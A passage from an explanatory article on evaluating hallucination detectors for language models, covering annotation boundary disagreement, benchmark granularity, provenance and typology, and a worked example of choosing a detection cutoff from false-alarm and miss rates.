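For example, suppose a model writes "People first walked on the Moon in 1968." and a detector marks only "1968". If the human annotator also marked only the year, the detector gets a perfect score. If the annotator marked "in 1968", the detector found four of seven characters, for an F1 of 73%. If the annotator marked the whole sentence, it found four of 40, for an F1 of 18%. If the metric measures only whether the detector flagged the right sentence, it gets a perfect score again.

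People often disagree about such boundaries. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts that several people had annotated and scored each person's marks against the others'. The F1 for exactly matching passages was 29% when the reference contained the text that most of the others had marked, but 7% when it contained everything that anyone else had marked. Their proposed metric, which accepts any mark inside the reference passage, rose from 41% to 75% with the same change. They also show that it can be exploited by marking a single character in every reference passage, which earns a perfect score.

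Benchmarks differ in granularity, which is the unit they label. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is false, a benchmark that labels whole answers counts the answer as a hallucination, while one that labels claims scores it 95% correct.

Provenance is where the errors in a dataset come from. RAGTruth collects errors that models made in ordinary tasks. PsiloQA makes errors more likely by withholding the passage that a question depends on, and HaluEval has a model write false answers deliberately. Deliberate errors can be much easier to detect than errors a model makes on its own. In the study by Lee, Seo and Lim, a probe direction that worked well on ready-made wrong answers was no better than guessing on a model's own wrong answers.

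Benchmarks differ in typology, meaning which errors their labels distinguish. RAGTruth labels a date that contradicts the source as a conflict and a detail that is not in the source as baseless information. HaluEval has one label for both, so a detector that caught every contradiction but missed every unsupported addition could get a mediocre score, and the labels would not show why.

A published AUROC is therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector will work on someone else's task. Users can get a better estimate by labeling a few hundred of their own model's answers and running two or three candidate detectors on them.

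### Choosing a cutoff

Those labeled answers also let the user choose a cutoff, which AUROC doesn't provide. Three numbers determine what happens at a given cutoff: the share of answers that are wrong, *e*; the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, *d*; and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, *f*. The share of flagged answers that are actually wrong is:

*ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

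Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. At a medium cutoff, the detector flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers (70%) and 90 of the 900 right ones (10%). So 44% of its 160 flags are correct, and it misses 30 errors. The table compares this cutoff with one that flags fewer answers and one that flags more.

| Cutoff | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Total flags | Flags that are justified | Errors that pass |
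|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 (50%) | 27 (3%) | 77 | 65% | 50 |
| Medium | 70 (70%) | 90 (10%) | 160 | 44% | 30 |
| Loose | 90 (90%) | 270 (30%) | 360 | 25% | 10 |

This detector has an AUROC of about 87%, higher than the average of any detector in OpenHalDet, and it still produces many false alarms.

The right cutoff depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged answer, moving from the strict cutoff to the medium one adds 83 checks and catches 20 more errors, or about 21 minutes per extra error. Moving from medium to loose adds 200 checks for another 20 errors, or 50 minutes each. Spending 50 minutes to catch one error may be too much for a trivia app, but it is worthwhile when the answers are drug doses for a hospital.

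When the model improves, a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms. If only 2% of the answers are wrong and the detector works as well as before, the medium cutoff flags 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and misses six errors. Seven of every eight flags are then false alarms, and the person checking them may stop taking them seriously.
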